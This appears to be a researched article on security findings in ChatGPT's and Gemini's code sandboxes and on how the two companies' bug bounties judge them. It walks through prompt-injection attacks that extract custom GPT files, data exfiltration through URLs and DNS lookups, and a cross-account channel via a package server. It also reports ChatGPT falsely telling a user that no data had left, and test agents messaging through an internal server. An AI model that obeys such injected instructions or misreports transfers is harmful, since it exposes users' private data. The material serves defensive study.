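In 2023 a user's simultaneous chats shared one disk, and someone who had helped build Code Interpreter saw no security problem in that. But after custom GPTs launched in November 2023, users could open a GPT written by a stranger, and it used the same container as their own chats.

Rehberger reported this to OpenAI early that month, probably within days of the launch. His post about the problem, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, describes a test that any user could repeat:

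1. Upload a file in an ordinary ChatGPT chat, then ask for the container's host name and a list of the files in `/mnt/data`.
2. Open somebody else's custom GPT that has Code Interpreter switched on.
3. Ask the same questions there.

The second chat showed the same host name and listed the private file, which the custom GPT could also overwrite. A user who had uploaded a CSV file of personal finances in one chat would therefore have exposed it to any such GPT they opened next.

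The documents that builders give a GPT to consult, called knowledge files, were also at risk. As soon as the GPT used Code Interpreter, ChatGPT copied these files into the user's shared container. For example, if an employee used a private GPT containing the company's price list and then opened a public GPT, the public GPT could read the list.

The attacker in this case was the builder of a malicious GPT. Each user had a separate container, so the GPT could reach only the files of the person using it. That person also had to open the GPT before the container reset. Rehberger couldn't determine when resets happened, and a command he had once used to force one no longer worked.

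A GPT that reads a file in the container still needs a way to send it to the GPT's builder, such as an Action, which is a connection to an outside service. According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT shows the user what an Action will send and where, then asks for approval. Rehberger tested reading and overwriting files, but not sending them out. Even without sending data out, a GPT could do harm by altering the figures in a spreadsheet that the user later downloads.

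OpenAI confirmed that the sharing was a security problem but didn't answer Rehberger's later questions about it. He published his findings after more than 90 days. By then OpenAI had turned Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs, and it fixed the sharing in May 2024. In a test the following month, described in *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a file written in one chat did not appear in another, which is consistent with the fix.

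### Downloading a builder's files

A GPT's users can also take files from its builder. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 16 GPTs by OpenAI and 200 by other people. They typed the requests themselves, a method they called prompt injection. If a GPT had Code Interpreter, they asked it to convert a file to another format and provide a download link. They made up to three attempts on each GPT.

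The "200+" in the title refers mostly to instructions, which the researchers extracted from 210 of the 216 GPTs. They tried to get files from only 24 GPTs and succeeded every time. Ten of those 24 didn't have Code Interpreter, so their files came out as text in the chat, which is weaker evidence than a download. In the paper's example, the GPT offered the first 50 lines.

The researchers also tested whether a builder could protect a file by instructing the GPT to refuse requests for it. Four of them, all experienced in this kind of attack, had up to ten tries each, and all four got the file. They needed one to five tries when the GPT had Code Interpreter and one to eight when it didn't.

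Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, used a larger sample and a stricter measure. They randomly picked 450 GPTs that had knowledge files and tried to download the originals:

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that leaked files | Files leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

OpenAI had tried to prevent such downloads. Code Interpreter put the knowledge files in `/mnt/data`, but only the builder could download them from there. Anyone else who clicked a download link got a "File not found" error. The researchers got around this by having the GPT copy the file first. The system treated the copy as a new file, which the user could download.

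The sandbox has to let code read the knowledge files so that the GPT can analyze them. Code that can read a file can also copy its contents elsewhere, so a rule that protects only the original file does little to prevent leaks.

When GPTs didn't have Code Interpreter, Yu and colleagues still extracted file contents from all ten, while Shen and colleagues extracted no files from 154. The results differ because Yu and colleagues accepted text in the chat, while Shen and colleagues counted only original files. A GPT without a sandbox has nowhere to copy a file, but it can still repeat what it has read. Shen and colleagues also found another leak that didn't depend on Code Interpreter. When a GPT searched its knowledge files, ChatGPT sent the full text of some of them to the user's browser in messages that the page didn't display. This affected 55.3% of the files in the GPTs they tested. Switching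 off Code Interpreter therefore protected the original files, but their text could often still be extracted.

They multiplied the leak rate (284 leaks in 296 tests) by the 83,208 GPTs on their July 2024 list that had both knowledge files and Code Interpreter, and estimated that about 79,800 public GPTs were at risk. The sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the estimate is reasonable for that date.

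Some of the files belonged to people other than the GPTs' builders. Two of the researchers examined 566 of the PDFs and classified 163 as copyright infringements, including books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly. They also found internal forms from a listed company and training materials for exams priced at more than $2,000.

The download failed with 12 of the 296 GPTs. Six couldn't produce working links for any file. The builders of the other six had instructed them not to reveal the files, so the researchers tested three such instructions on GPTs of their own. One blocked downloads by itself but failed in all three combinations with other ordinary instructions. Another failed by itself but worked in one combination. The most reliable instruction explicitly banned downloading and copying, but in one combination the GPT still released one of four test files.

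A builder can't rely on a defense that depends so heavily on the rest of the GPT's instructions. OpenAI could fix the problem more reliably by changing what the system lets users download. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report, but the researchers don't mention a fix.

### A program that waits for the next document

Something ChatGPT read earlier can also harm a document the user uploads later in the same session. For example, Park's background program replaced the links in uploaded Word and Excel files.

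The likely attacker is a third party using a prompt injection, and the attack works only if the user uploads a document in the same session. Park asked ChatGPT directly to create and run the program, so his test doesn't show how often text in a stranger's document would lead ChatGPT to start such a program.

Park adds in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* that an attacker could encode the program or rewrite it for each attack to make it harder to recognize. The harm could also spread beyond ChatGPT's users. If someone emailed an altered report to 20 colleagues, all of them would receive the attacker's links.

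Park recommends restricting background programs and checking whether files have changed. The second measure is difficult because users often upload documents for ChatGPT to edit, and comparing hashes would flag every legitimate edit. A more useful check would compare the document's links before and after, and warn the user about any new destination.

Park reports a fix for the Excel error he found, but none for the background program. Giving each chat its own file system limits the damage to documents in that chat. ChatGPT Work's shared folder might give a similar program access to far more documents.

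### Sending data out through a web address

The container's network block can't stop data from leaving through a tool that runs outside the container. In a 2023 test by the technology site Tom's Hardware, instructions on a web page caused ChatGPT to send a user's uploaded files to an outside server. The data left when ChatGPT loaded a web address, and the container itself made no connection.

For example, if a file contained the password "maple", a malicious page could have ChatGPT open an address on the attacker's site that ends in `?note=maple`. The attacker's server records the request even if no page exists at that address.

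eSecurity Planet describes a related attack called ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated in September 2025. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information for longer reports. A malicious email contained hidden instructions, and when the agent had access to the user's Gmail account, it took sensitive information from the inbox and sent it to the attacker's server. The attacker only had to send the email.

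Check Point Research later found that ChatGPT's web search did not let sensitive chat content leave in a specially written URL. But neither this protection nor the container's network block covered DNS, the system for looking up domain names, and the researchers found that data could leave that way.

### How a name lookup carries data

A program finds the numerical address behind a name such as `www.example.com` by sending the name to a DNS server called a resolver. The resolver finds the server responsible for that name and requests the address from it.

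The owner of a domain can run the DNS server that answers lookups for it and record every name that other computers request. Suppose an attacker owns `attacker.example`, and a program in the sandbox looks up `maple.attacker.example`. The resolver passes the full name to the attacker's server, so the attacker receives the word "maple" even though the program contacted only the resolver, which the network allowed it to use.

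An attacker can send information back in the replies, a few characters at a time, to a program in the sandbox that puts the characters together. The two sides can then exchange messages even though the firewall blocks every ordinary connection between them.

Leaking data through DNS lookups is slow because DNS limits a full name to 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. If 200 of those characters hold data, and each is one of 32 letters and digits, each character carries five bits and each lookup carries 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A 1,000-byte summary needs eight lookups, but a 10 MB document needs 80,000. An attacker therefore has good reason to have ChatGPT pick out the most valuable information first.

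A company can close this route by limiting the DNS resolver to approved names, such as those of its own internal servers. It can also block all lookups, but then programs in the sandbox can't find any other machine by name. Check Point describes DNS as part of the normal operation of ChatGPT's sandbox, although DNS didn't work there in June 2024. The package installers that appeared in the meantime may have needed it, since their settings referred to OpenAI's internal server by name.

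### Aizen's account of a dismissed report

A year earlier, Kai Aizen, an independent security researcher, had described a different way to leak data through DNS. The only source for this case is his own website. In *RCE & DNS Exfiltration in ChatGPT Canvas*, Aizen (2025) writes that he began investigating ChatGPT in December 2024 and reported his results in January 2025, and that OpenAI dismissed the report the same month.

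In the attack he describes, an attacker would send someone a malicious pickle file and hope that they asked ChatGPT to analyze it. Pickle is a Python format for saving data, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. The hidden code would collect information from the sandbox and print it as a series of website names.

Aizen writes that when ChatGPT's Canvas editor displayed these names, the user's browser looked them up, and the attacker's DNS server could record them. Browsers can look up the name in a link before anyone clicks it, so that the page opens faster. A firewall around OpenAI's container couldn't stop these lookups because they would come from the user's computer.

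Hidden code in Aizen's pickle file tried to open a connection, and the resulting "Connection refused" error shows that the code ran. Users may not expect a data file to contain a program, so the risk would be real if ChatGPT loaded such files without checking them.

His evidence for the browser lookups is weaker. The log he published comes from a DNS server on his own computer, and it records requests from that computer for a domain he had set up there. The entries would look the same whether Canvas triggered the lookups or he made them by hand. They are dated 1 June, which is outside the research period he gives. A recording of ChatGPT's page causing a lookup at an outside server would have been much more convincing.

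It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything. Aizen's timeline has the words "Silent Patch" next to the entry about the dismissal, but he doesn't describe a test that worked before the supposed patch and failed afterwards.

Aizen argues that OpenAI should have taken the pickle problem more seriously because Meta fixed a similar one in its Llama Stack software within 11 days. The comparison is limited because users are normally allowed to run code in ChatGPT's sandbox. His proposed route out of the sandbox is therefore more important than the pickle problem, but there is less evidence for it.

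Aizen tried to gain administrator rights on the machine, which few other explorers attempted. He tested three well-known Linux attacks, including Dirty COW, and reports that all three failed. He credits kernel patches for stopping Dirty COW, but gVisor could also have stopped it, because the attack targets Linux kernel code that a program under gVisor doesn't use directly.

A later case supports the idea that displaying content can leak it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which display web content in the chat. Specially written content could bypass Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive ChatGPT setting, and send chat data out. OpenAI has patched the flaw. The case shows that an attacker may not need the container's network, though it doesn't confirm Aizen's claim about Canvas.

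### The leak that Check Point demonstrated

Check Point published much better evidence on 30 March 2026. The container itself made the lookups, and the researchers' server received private information from a ChatGPT conversation.

An attacker first had to get malicious instructions into the chat. Check Point suggests that an attacker could disguise them as a popular prompt for improving ChatGPT's answers or as a trick for unlocking paid features. The second disguise is especially plausible because someone who expects a hack may not be surprised by a long prompt full of unreadable text. After the user pasted the prompt, each new message could leak.

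A custom GPT made the attack easier, since its builder could hide the instructions in the GPT and wait for people to use it. OpenAI doesn't give builders access to users' conversations, so the attack would also have bypassed a privacy protection.

To test the attack, the researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor:

1. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name.
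2. The user described some symptoms and asked for help with the results.
3. The GPT gave a medical assessment in the chat.
4. Code in the container sent the patient's name and the assessment out through DNS.
5. The researchers' server put the pieces back together.

The user saw no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said that it hadn't and that the file was in a secure internal location, although the researchers' server had already received the name and assessment.

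According to Check Point, the model operated as if the container couldn't send data out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's permission. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, but it is consistent with the model's false answer. It also shows a risk of relying on a model to restrict its own tool use, because the restrictions depend on the model having accurate information about what the tools can do.

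The researchers also used DNS replies to send commands into the container and received the results, which gave them a remote shell. They could do roughly what the user could do in that container, without the user's permission, but they did not gain control of the host machine. The commands and results bypassed the checks on ChatGPT's normal replies.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem internally. It had finished its fix by 20 February, more than a month before the report came out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use. This is not conclusive, because victims would have seen an ordinary conversation and had little reason to report anything.

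The finding doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss Aizen's report. Both attacks used DNS, but his depended on lookups by the user's browser, which a fix to the container's network wouldn't have affected.

### A package server that connected different accounts

Check Point's next finding was an attack that crossed the boundary between customers. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev, described it on Check Point Research's site on 8 September 2026. The attack needed no internet connection and no server belonging to the attacker.

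ChatGPT's containers got their software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing packages. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't connect to each other, but they could connect to the same server.

Artifactory lets users attach extra information, called properties, to the items it stores, such as a note that a package has been tested. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could add properties, and any other container could read them. The researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another moments later. They split messages that were too long for one property.

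This gave an attacker somewhere to leave messages, but not direct access to anyone's files. The attack also needed help from ChatGPT in the victim's account:

1. The attacker got an instruction into the victim's session through a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. It directed ChatGPT to check certain properties on the package server.
2. From another account, the attacker left a task in those properties.
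3. The victim sent an ordinary message. While answering it, ChatGPT also read the task and carried it out with the victim's permissions.
4. ChatGPT wrote the result to the package server, and the attacker's container read it.

In the researchers' test, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering a single message. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), an attacker could also get the conversation history and files.

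The attack worked only if the attacker had planted the instruction and the victim had connected Gmail, though TechRadar's headline could give the impression that any stranger could open any user's inbox. However, the attack required no stolen password, and the victim could trigger it with an ordinary question.

The victim's only visible clue was a label next to ChatGPT's reply. According to medianet, ChatGPT recorded the label only after the data had been read, so an attentive user might have noticed something odd, but too late to prevent the theft.

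The "Always ask" setting, which eSecurity Planet recommends, might also have helped because it makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app performs an action. A user who had asked for a recipe would have had good reason to refuse a request to search Gmail. The setting offers less protection for information already in the chat, because ChatGPT doesn't need a connected app to read it.

In this attack, the data moved from one container to a shared internal server and from there to another container, so blocking every route to the internet, including DNS, would not have stopped it. Installing a package normally requires permission to read from such a server but not to attach properties to its contents, so making the server read-only for containers would have removed this channel without blocking package installation.

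The shared properties might also have exposed a victim's data to many accounts besides the attacker's. If the attacker didn't encrypt the data, other customers who knew where to look could have read it too.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory server. In January 2026, Willison had described an internal package server in ChatGPT's sandbox, but no one has confirmed whether it was the same server or whether his post influenced the research.

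OpenAI may have had another reason to shut the server down. In a technical report on a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its test agents had been exchanging messages through an internal Artifactory server in May. Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the break-in, and that both cases began with the same shared service.

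## What do the OpenAI and Google bug bounties reward, and how did the companies respond?

Both companies pay for sandbox escapes and for attacks that reach other people's data. OpenAI doesn't pay anyone for running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox, because it considers this normal use. The unclear cases mostly involve confidential files that a company left in a sandbox by mistake.

OpenAI and Google responded very differently to the two best-known investigations. OpenAI showed interest in only one of the flaws Figueroa reported, while Google gave Carta and Gardner the top award at an event it had invited them to.

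### OpenAI's rewards

OpenAI opened its bug bounty program on 11 April 2023, less than three weeks after the first users got Code Interpreter. Rewards ranged from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for others, handles the reports and payments.

OpenAI's bug bounty covered flaws in its systems but not harmful answers from its models. TechTarget reported in 2023 that, according to the program's Bugcrowd page, model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Programmers can usually fix a broken login page by correcting particular lines of code, but no single line makes ChatGPT give bad advice. OpenAI had a separate form for reporting such problems.

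In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (*Security on the path to AGI*). It raised the maximum again in November 2026, to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

The latest increase in OpenAI's top reward comes entirely from bonuses. Schock (2026) reports in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* that the basic reward for an exceptional finding is still $100,000. Bonuses for good reports, loyalty and taking part in special campaigns can add about $72,000. Other critical flaws in ChatGPT earn up to $30,000. The campaigns pay extra for flaws in new features for a limited time, which could draw researchers to parts of the sandbox that few outsiders have tested.

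### How to prove an escape

Willison quoted the rules on Code Interpreter in November 2024. Anyone who thought they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of `uname -a` in their report. OpenAI listed these signs that code was still inside:

- `uname -a` shows a kernel version from 2016, which is fixed text in gVisor.
- `whoami` prints `sandbox`.
- `ps`, which lists running programs, shows `sandbox` as the only user.

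A researcher can run all three checks in a minute and avoid sending a mistaken report. However, the checks are now less reliable, because someone who relied on the 2024 wording could see a different username and a newer kernel while still inside the sandbox. OpenAI may have updated the rules since.

The checks also don't cover leaks between users or chats. Rehberger found that custom GPTs shared a container with a user's own chats. All his commands ran inside the sandbox, but OpenAI still confirmed a security problem. The rule excludes running code in the sandbox, but not every problem a researcher might find by doing so.

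### What the Safety Bug Bounty added

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm but might not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It still excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500.

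The program covers prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in a web page, that make a victim's AI agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time.

Park's program for changing links in Word and Excel files would not meet this standard on the evidence he published, because he didn't test it with a prompt injection.

The program also accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, and of vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. The source code in `/home/sandbox/.openai_internal/` probably doesn't qualify, because OpenAI openly let users read the files there. SecurityWeek also reports that the new program follows the security program's rules with some additions, so the exclusion for code run in the sandbox presumably still applies.

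A researcher would have a better case with a file that OpenAI had left in the sandbox by accident, such as a confidential plan for an unreleased product. A working password to an internal system would probably belong in the security program, which covers reports of access to data or features beyond a user's permissions. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the programs, and the security program can pay much more.

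### Google's programs

Google has run a general bounty program for its web services since November 2010. Its rules cover nearly all services that handle reasonably sensitive user data, including those on google.com.

In October 2023, Google's criteria for reports about AI excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, and any issue Google already knew about (Google, 2023). The second exclusion would probably rule out a reward for reporting the Python source code in Gemini's sandbox, because Google's security team had approved its exposure before launch.

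Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need fixing, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features. Google may want to keep such a feature and add protections around it. Code execution fits this description well, since Google can't remove the ability to run code without removing the feature, but it can filter the requests that the code sends to other services.

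Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. Bonuses for a good report or a novel attack can raise the maximum to $30,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Gemini among the flagship products.

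Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a flaw must depend on interaction with a generative AI system to qualify as an AI issue. This definition could exclude some sandbox findings. Carta and Gardner copied Google's program out of the sandbox by running their own Python directly, so the model was not essential. Their attempt to insert text into Gemini's planning step fits the definition much better.

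Before Google's AI bug bounty program existed, Carta reported that Google offered $100,000 for escaping Gemini's sandbox. That is more than three times the program's maximum reward, so an escape may fall under different rules. It's unclear whether Google still offers that amount.

A researcher could also look for an escape by studying gVisor's public source code. Google suspended its bounty program for open-source software in October 2026 because it was receiving a growing number of automated reports, most of them invalid. But according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, Google directs reports of flaws closely linked to its AI or cloud products to the bounty programs for those products. A gVisor flaw that affected Gemini would therefore probably still be eligible for a reward.

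### Working beside Google's engineers

The bugSWAT events give selected researchers much more help than an ordinary bounty program. Carta (2024) recalls in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* that the 2023 event for AI products had fewer than 20 places. His group spent a day with Google's bounty team in a Las Vegas hotel suite, where engineers checked the source code and told the researchers whether their ideas were worth pursuing.

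Joseph Thacker, one of the group, had already found a way to get Bard to describe an image that another user had uploaded. When a user uploaded an image, the request contained the path to the stored file, and Thacker put one user's path into another user's request.

Google's cloud website attached signatures to some requests so that its servers could detect changes. Thacker asked how Google created the signatures, and an engineer looked at the code and discovered that the secret key was an ordinary sentence written into the program. Google's staff thought the researchers probably couldn't have guessed the key, and debated in front of them whether the discovery deserved a bounty. Google paid the group an additional reward, of $1,000.

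A year before Carta and Gardner found the Gemini files, Google had paid for an internal weakness that outsiders had no obvious way to exploit. But it did so at an event for invited researchers, so an uninvited researcher can't count on the same treatment.

An invitation also makes it easier to get permission for risky tests. The group found that extra signatures in a request slowed Google's server. After getting approval, they sent a request with a million signatures, and the server took 109 seconds to respond. Figueroa, who had no such arrangement, said legal reasons kept him from uploading malicious scripts to try to escape ChatGPT's sandbox.

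### Which findings qualify

The table applies the rules and past decisions to the main kinds of finding. "Probably" marks cases where the companies haven't given a direct answer.

| Finding | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands or listing ordinary files | Out of scope | Probably no reward, since running code is an intended feature |
| Reading code that the company knowingly left in the sandbox | Probably no reward | Probably no reward, since Google already knows about it |
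| Finding confidential files left by mistake | Possibly the Safety Bug Bounty | Recognized at bugSWAT in 2024, but unclear under the AI program |
| Stealing a user's data through prompt injection | Up to $7,500 in the Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Up to $15,000 before bonuses for a flagship product |
| Reaching another account's data without permission | Security program | AI program if the attack depends on the model, otherwise probably the general program |
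| Escaping to the host | Security program, with `uname -a` output | $100,000, as Carta reported it |

### OpenAI's answers to Figueroa

Figueroa thought he had found enough to claim a reward. On OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, he saw a possible payment of $20,000, but then read that his discovery was out of scope.

He did report his findings to OpenAI. BleepingComputer's article of 14 November 2024, which Wancore republished, refers to five flaws. OpenAI showed interest in only one of them and didn't share any plans to restrict access further. The article doesn't identify which one, so it's hard to tell whether that flaw concerned the sandbox or the instructions and files in custom GPTs.

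An OpenAI spokesperson told BleepingComputer that the company was looking into the issues, but OpenAI told Dark Reading that it didn't consider any of them a vulnerability or unexpected behavior.

Figueroa read the rules similarly and wrote that OpenAI also treated extracting a custom GPT's instructions and knowledge files as out of scope. The passage Willison quotes excludes only code execution, so Figueroa may have relied on other parts of the rules or on his own interpretation.

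OpenAI defended the file downloads by pointing to its warnings. The page for building a custom GPT told builders that "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled." But Shen and colleagues later found that ChatGPT also blocked downloads of the original files, so OpenAI was trying to prevent some of the downloads it warned about. A builder who saw the warning would still have been wise to leave out anything confidential.

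### Google's answers to Carta and Gardner

The day after Carta and Gardner copied out the program, Google's security team worked with them in a hotel suite. The team found no problem with the Python source code or the message handler, but confirmed that Google had included the confidential proto files by mistake.

Carta writes that he and Gardner reported the proto files because they knew Google considered such files highly confidential. Other explorers might have mistaken them for harmless technical files. Carta doesn't mention a cash payment besides the Most Valuable Hacker award. The award shows that Google valued the work, but it doesn't show what the proto files would have earned in Google's public program.

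By the time Carta published his account in March 2025, Google had removed the button that let users run code directly. The Google engineer who works on the sandbox said on Hacker News that the reason was "underutilization". The button had been the easiest way to explore Gemini's sandbox, but nothing in the engineer's explanation suggests that Google removed it to prevent that.

The engineer was speaking for himself, not for Google. He had posted Carta's article to the forum, though he thought its title was "a bit sensationalized", and answered questions about the sandbox. When Willison complained that his own unofficial list was the best documentation of ChatGPT's Python packages, the engineer called this "a very good point" and offered to talk to some people about it.

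### A report that OpenAI first rejected

Bounty programs can also misjudge a report because the reviewers can't reproduce the problem. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes such a case, involving the model's output rather than the sandbox. While using ChatGPT normally, Adam Uzonyi received what looked like another person's medical information.

According to Bugcrowd's records, reviewers closed his first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. They marked a later report as a duplicate. After he sent another, the reviewers reopened the case and told him that an internal review had confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". They rated the problem P1, the level for critical flaws. OpenAI fixed it and paid him $2,000.

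The abstract of Uzonyi's paper says OpenAI confirmed that the information was another user's, but a later passage on the same page says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal or health information. The safer conclusion is that OpenAI found a real flaw but hasn't publicly established whose information appeared or whether it was real.

Ivers had faced the same question in 2023, but a company has better evidence than an outsider because it can search its own records for the reported information. Uzonyi recommends that companies do this before closing any report of leaked personal data.

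Repeating the user's prompt is a poor substitute because a rare fault may not appear again. Repetition works much better for most findings inside the sandbox. If someone reports an unexpected file in ChatGPT's sandbox, a reviewer can usually run the same command and check for it.

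## Should a finding made inside the sandbox count as a vulnerability?

A reviewer who confirms that an unexpected file exists still has to decide whether it matters. Figueroa and OpenAI disagreed mainly about whether his findings mattered. Both accepted that ChatGPT had run his commands, but he thought this revealed a flaw, while OpenAI thought the product was working normally.

### The case for "no"

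A vulnerability normally lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, but a Code Interpreter user who lists a folder has gained no new access. In an online discussion of Figueroa's post, one commenter compared his findings to a report that AWS Lambda lets people run code. Lambda is an Amazon service that runs customers' programs, so such a report would only describe what the service is for.

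Willison similarly wrote in that discussion that OpenAI had designed Code Interpreter to let users list and download files, and that not much in the post felt like a security vulnerability to him.

This position also encourages sensible engineering, because a company that assumes users can read everything in the sandbox has to keep its secrets somewhere else. Treating every readable file as a flaw may waste effort on hiding files from people who can write programs to find them.

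Willison made one exception, for files that builders upload to custom GPTs. A builder may want a GPT to answer questions from a PDF without letting users download it. Willison suggested that OpenAI let builders choose, for each file, whether the GPT could search it, open it in Code Interpreter, or both. His exception shows a limit of the "no" position, because the PDF belongs to someone else even though users can download it with the same ordinary commands they use to download their own charts.

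### The case for "yes"

Figueroa told Dark Reading, "They're not documented features," and called the behavior "a pure design flaw". His own post is much milder. In one heading he describes the sandbox's behaviors as features, and he explains there why OpenAI counts only an escape as a bug. He later said that legal restrictions had kept him from publishing more, so the post may understate what he believed.

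The lack of documentation is a fair complaint, but a weak argument that the sandbox has a vulnerability. OpenAI had stated its intentions in its bug bounty rules, where few ordinary users would look. It could have fixed the documentation by adding a page to its help site, without changing the sandbox.

Users' expectations matter more. Figueroa said that people had put their organizations' private data into custom GPTs because they thought nobody else could get it. OpenAI replied that it had told builders in its documentation, "Don't include information you do not want the user to know". The warning is clear, but the internal company forms that Shen and colleagues later downloaded suggest that some builders missed or ignored it. When many people make the same mistake and expose private files, the design probably needs to change, even though a company shouldn't have to treat every misunderstanding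 as a security flaw.

Figueroa also argued that internal details would eventually help someone find a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the company has a fix. He had discovered the sandbox through an error message, and he said hackers find bugs the same way. If trial and error failed, he added, the model could help an attacker work out what to try next.

In 2023, *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* made a similar argument about the source code in OpenAI's internal folder. A commenter on the post replied that outsiders could guess much of the setup anyway, and that OpenAI could hardly stop them from checking their guesses.

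### The case for judging the content

Google accepted the exposure of the Python source code in `entry_point` but treated the exposure of the security protos in the same program as a mistake. Carta and Gardner had obtained both in one download, so the two exposures differed only in content.

Judging a finding by its content rather than by the effort it took fits what companies want to protect. A standard Linux settings file would be harmless even if finding it took a week.

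Outsiders often can't tell which files are confidential. The approved source code looked secret because it contained a string for detecting attempts to copy it, while the protos looked like dull technical files. Carta argues that bug hunters therefore need to learn what a company cares about, but he and Gardner had Google's security team in the room, and most researchers don't.

A company could also abuse this approach by deciding, after a report arrives, that it had never considered the file confidential. There is no sign that Google did this, and it admitted its mistake with the protos. Still, researchers have more reason to trust the decision if the company had already published a list of approved contents.

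### The argument over a title

The title of Carta's article said that he and Gardner had hacked Gemini and leaked its source code "(at least some part)". The title started an argument when the Google engineer who works on the sandbox posted the article to Hacker News. To many readers, "Gemini" means the language model, and the researchers had not obtained any of the model's code. Even the engineer thought the title exaggerated a bit. A moderator changed the title on the forum to refer to Gemini's Python sandbox.

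The critics had a good case, because the source code belonged to a program that runs Python and draws charts, and Google had already approved its exposure. Adding "at least some part" doesn't help, because a reader could still think the researchers had taken part of the model. In Carta's defense, Gemini is also the name of the whole product, which included the sandbox, and the protos were confidential.

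The moderator's change clarified which software the researchers had examined, but it couldn't settle whether "hacked" was a fair description. Someone who thinks only an escape counts would say that Carta and Gardner had used a button Google gave them. Others, who judge by what the researchers found, would say the two had done much of what a hacker does, because they found something Google meant to keep private.

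### Does a map help an attacker?

Figueroa's warning about zero-days conflicts with one of the oldest ideas in computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system "must not require secrecy" and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea from Kerckhoffs to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who put it as "The enemy knows the system being used."

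The principle covers a system's design, not its keys. For example, suppose an army changes its cipher machine's key every day. An enemy who steals the manual should learn nothing about the messages unless they also steal a key, which would let them read that day's messages.

A list of folders in ChatGPT's sandbox only describes how the sandbox is set up, while a password found there could give someone access to a system. Willison made a similar distinction when he described OpenAI's internal package server, publishing the server's name but removing the password.

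The distinction is less clear for software. *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing in Kerckhoffs's time, whereas modern software can have a sound design and still contain programming mistakes. This raises the question of whether the principle also covers source code. gVisor's developers publish both its design and its code, so its protection can't depend on keeping either secret. OpenAI also let users read the web application in ChatGPT's sandbox, though it did not publish the software on the other end of the connection.

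A map can be useful to attackers even if Kerckhoffs's principle holds. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-protected system can make an attacker's work harder, because the attacker first has to figure out how it works. The mistake is to rely on this. Pereira's attack on App Engine shows both points. The names of Google's internal services helped him, but the problem Google had to fix was his access to those services.

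How long a secret lasts also depends on how easily attackers can test their guesses. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes a 2004 article by Peter Swire on this. A hidden trap around a military base may work well against the first attack. Secrecy works much less well for something like a firewall, which attackers can easily probe many times, learning a bit each time.

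The inside of a chat sandbox is extremely easy to probe. A user can list a folder, make a mistake, open a new chat and try again. OpenAI's monitoring outside the sandbox is harder to probe, because an attacker can't see what sets off an alert and might lose the account on the first attempt. Secrecy is therefore more useful for the monitoring than for the sandbox's contents, and the explorers' maps don't show the monitoring.

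### Who looks at a closed system?

Secrecy may also keep away the people who would report flaws. Park and Park (2026) use game theory to study this effect in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. (Neither is the Sean Park who studied ChatGPT's sandbox.) In their simplest model, two hackers each choose between an open system, which takes no effort to examine, and a closed one, which does. A good hacker reports a flaw, while a bad hacker exploits or sells it and usually gains more.

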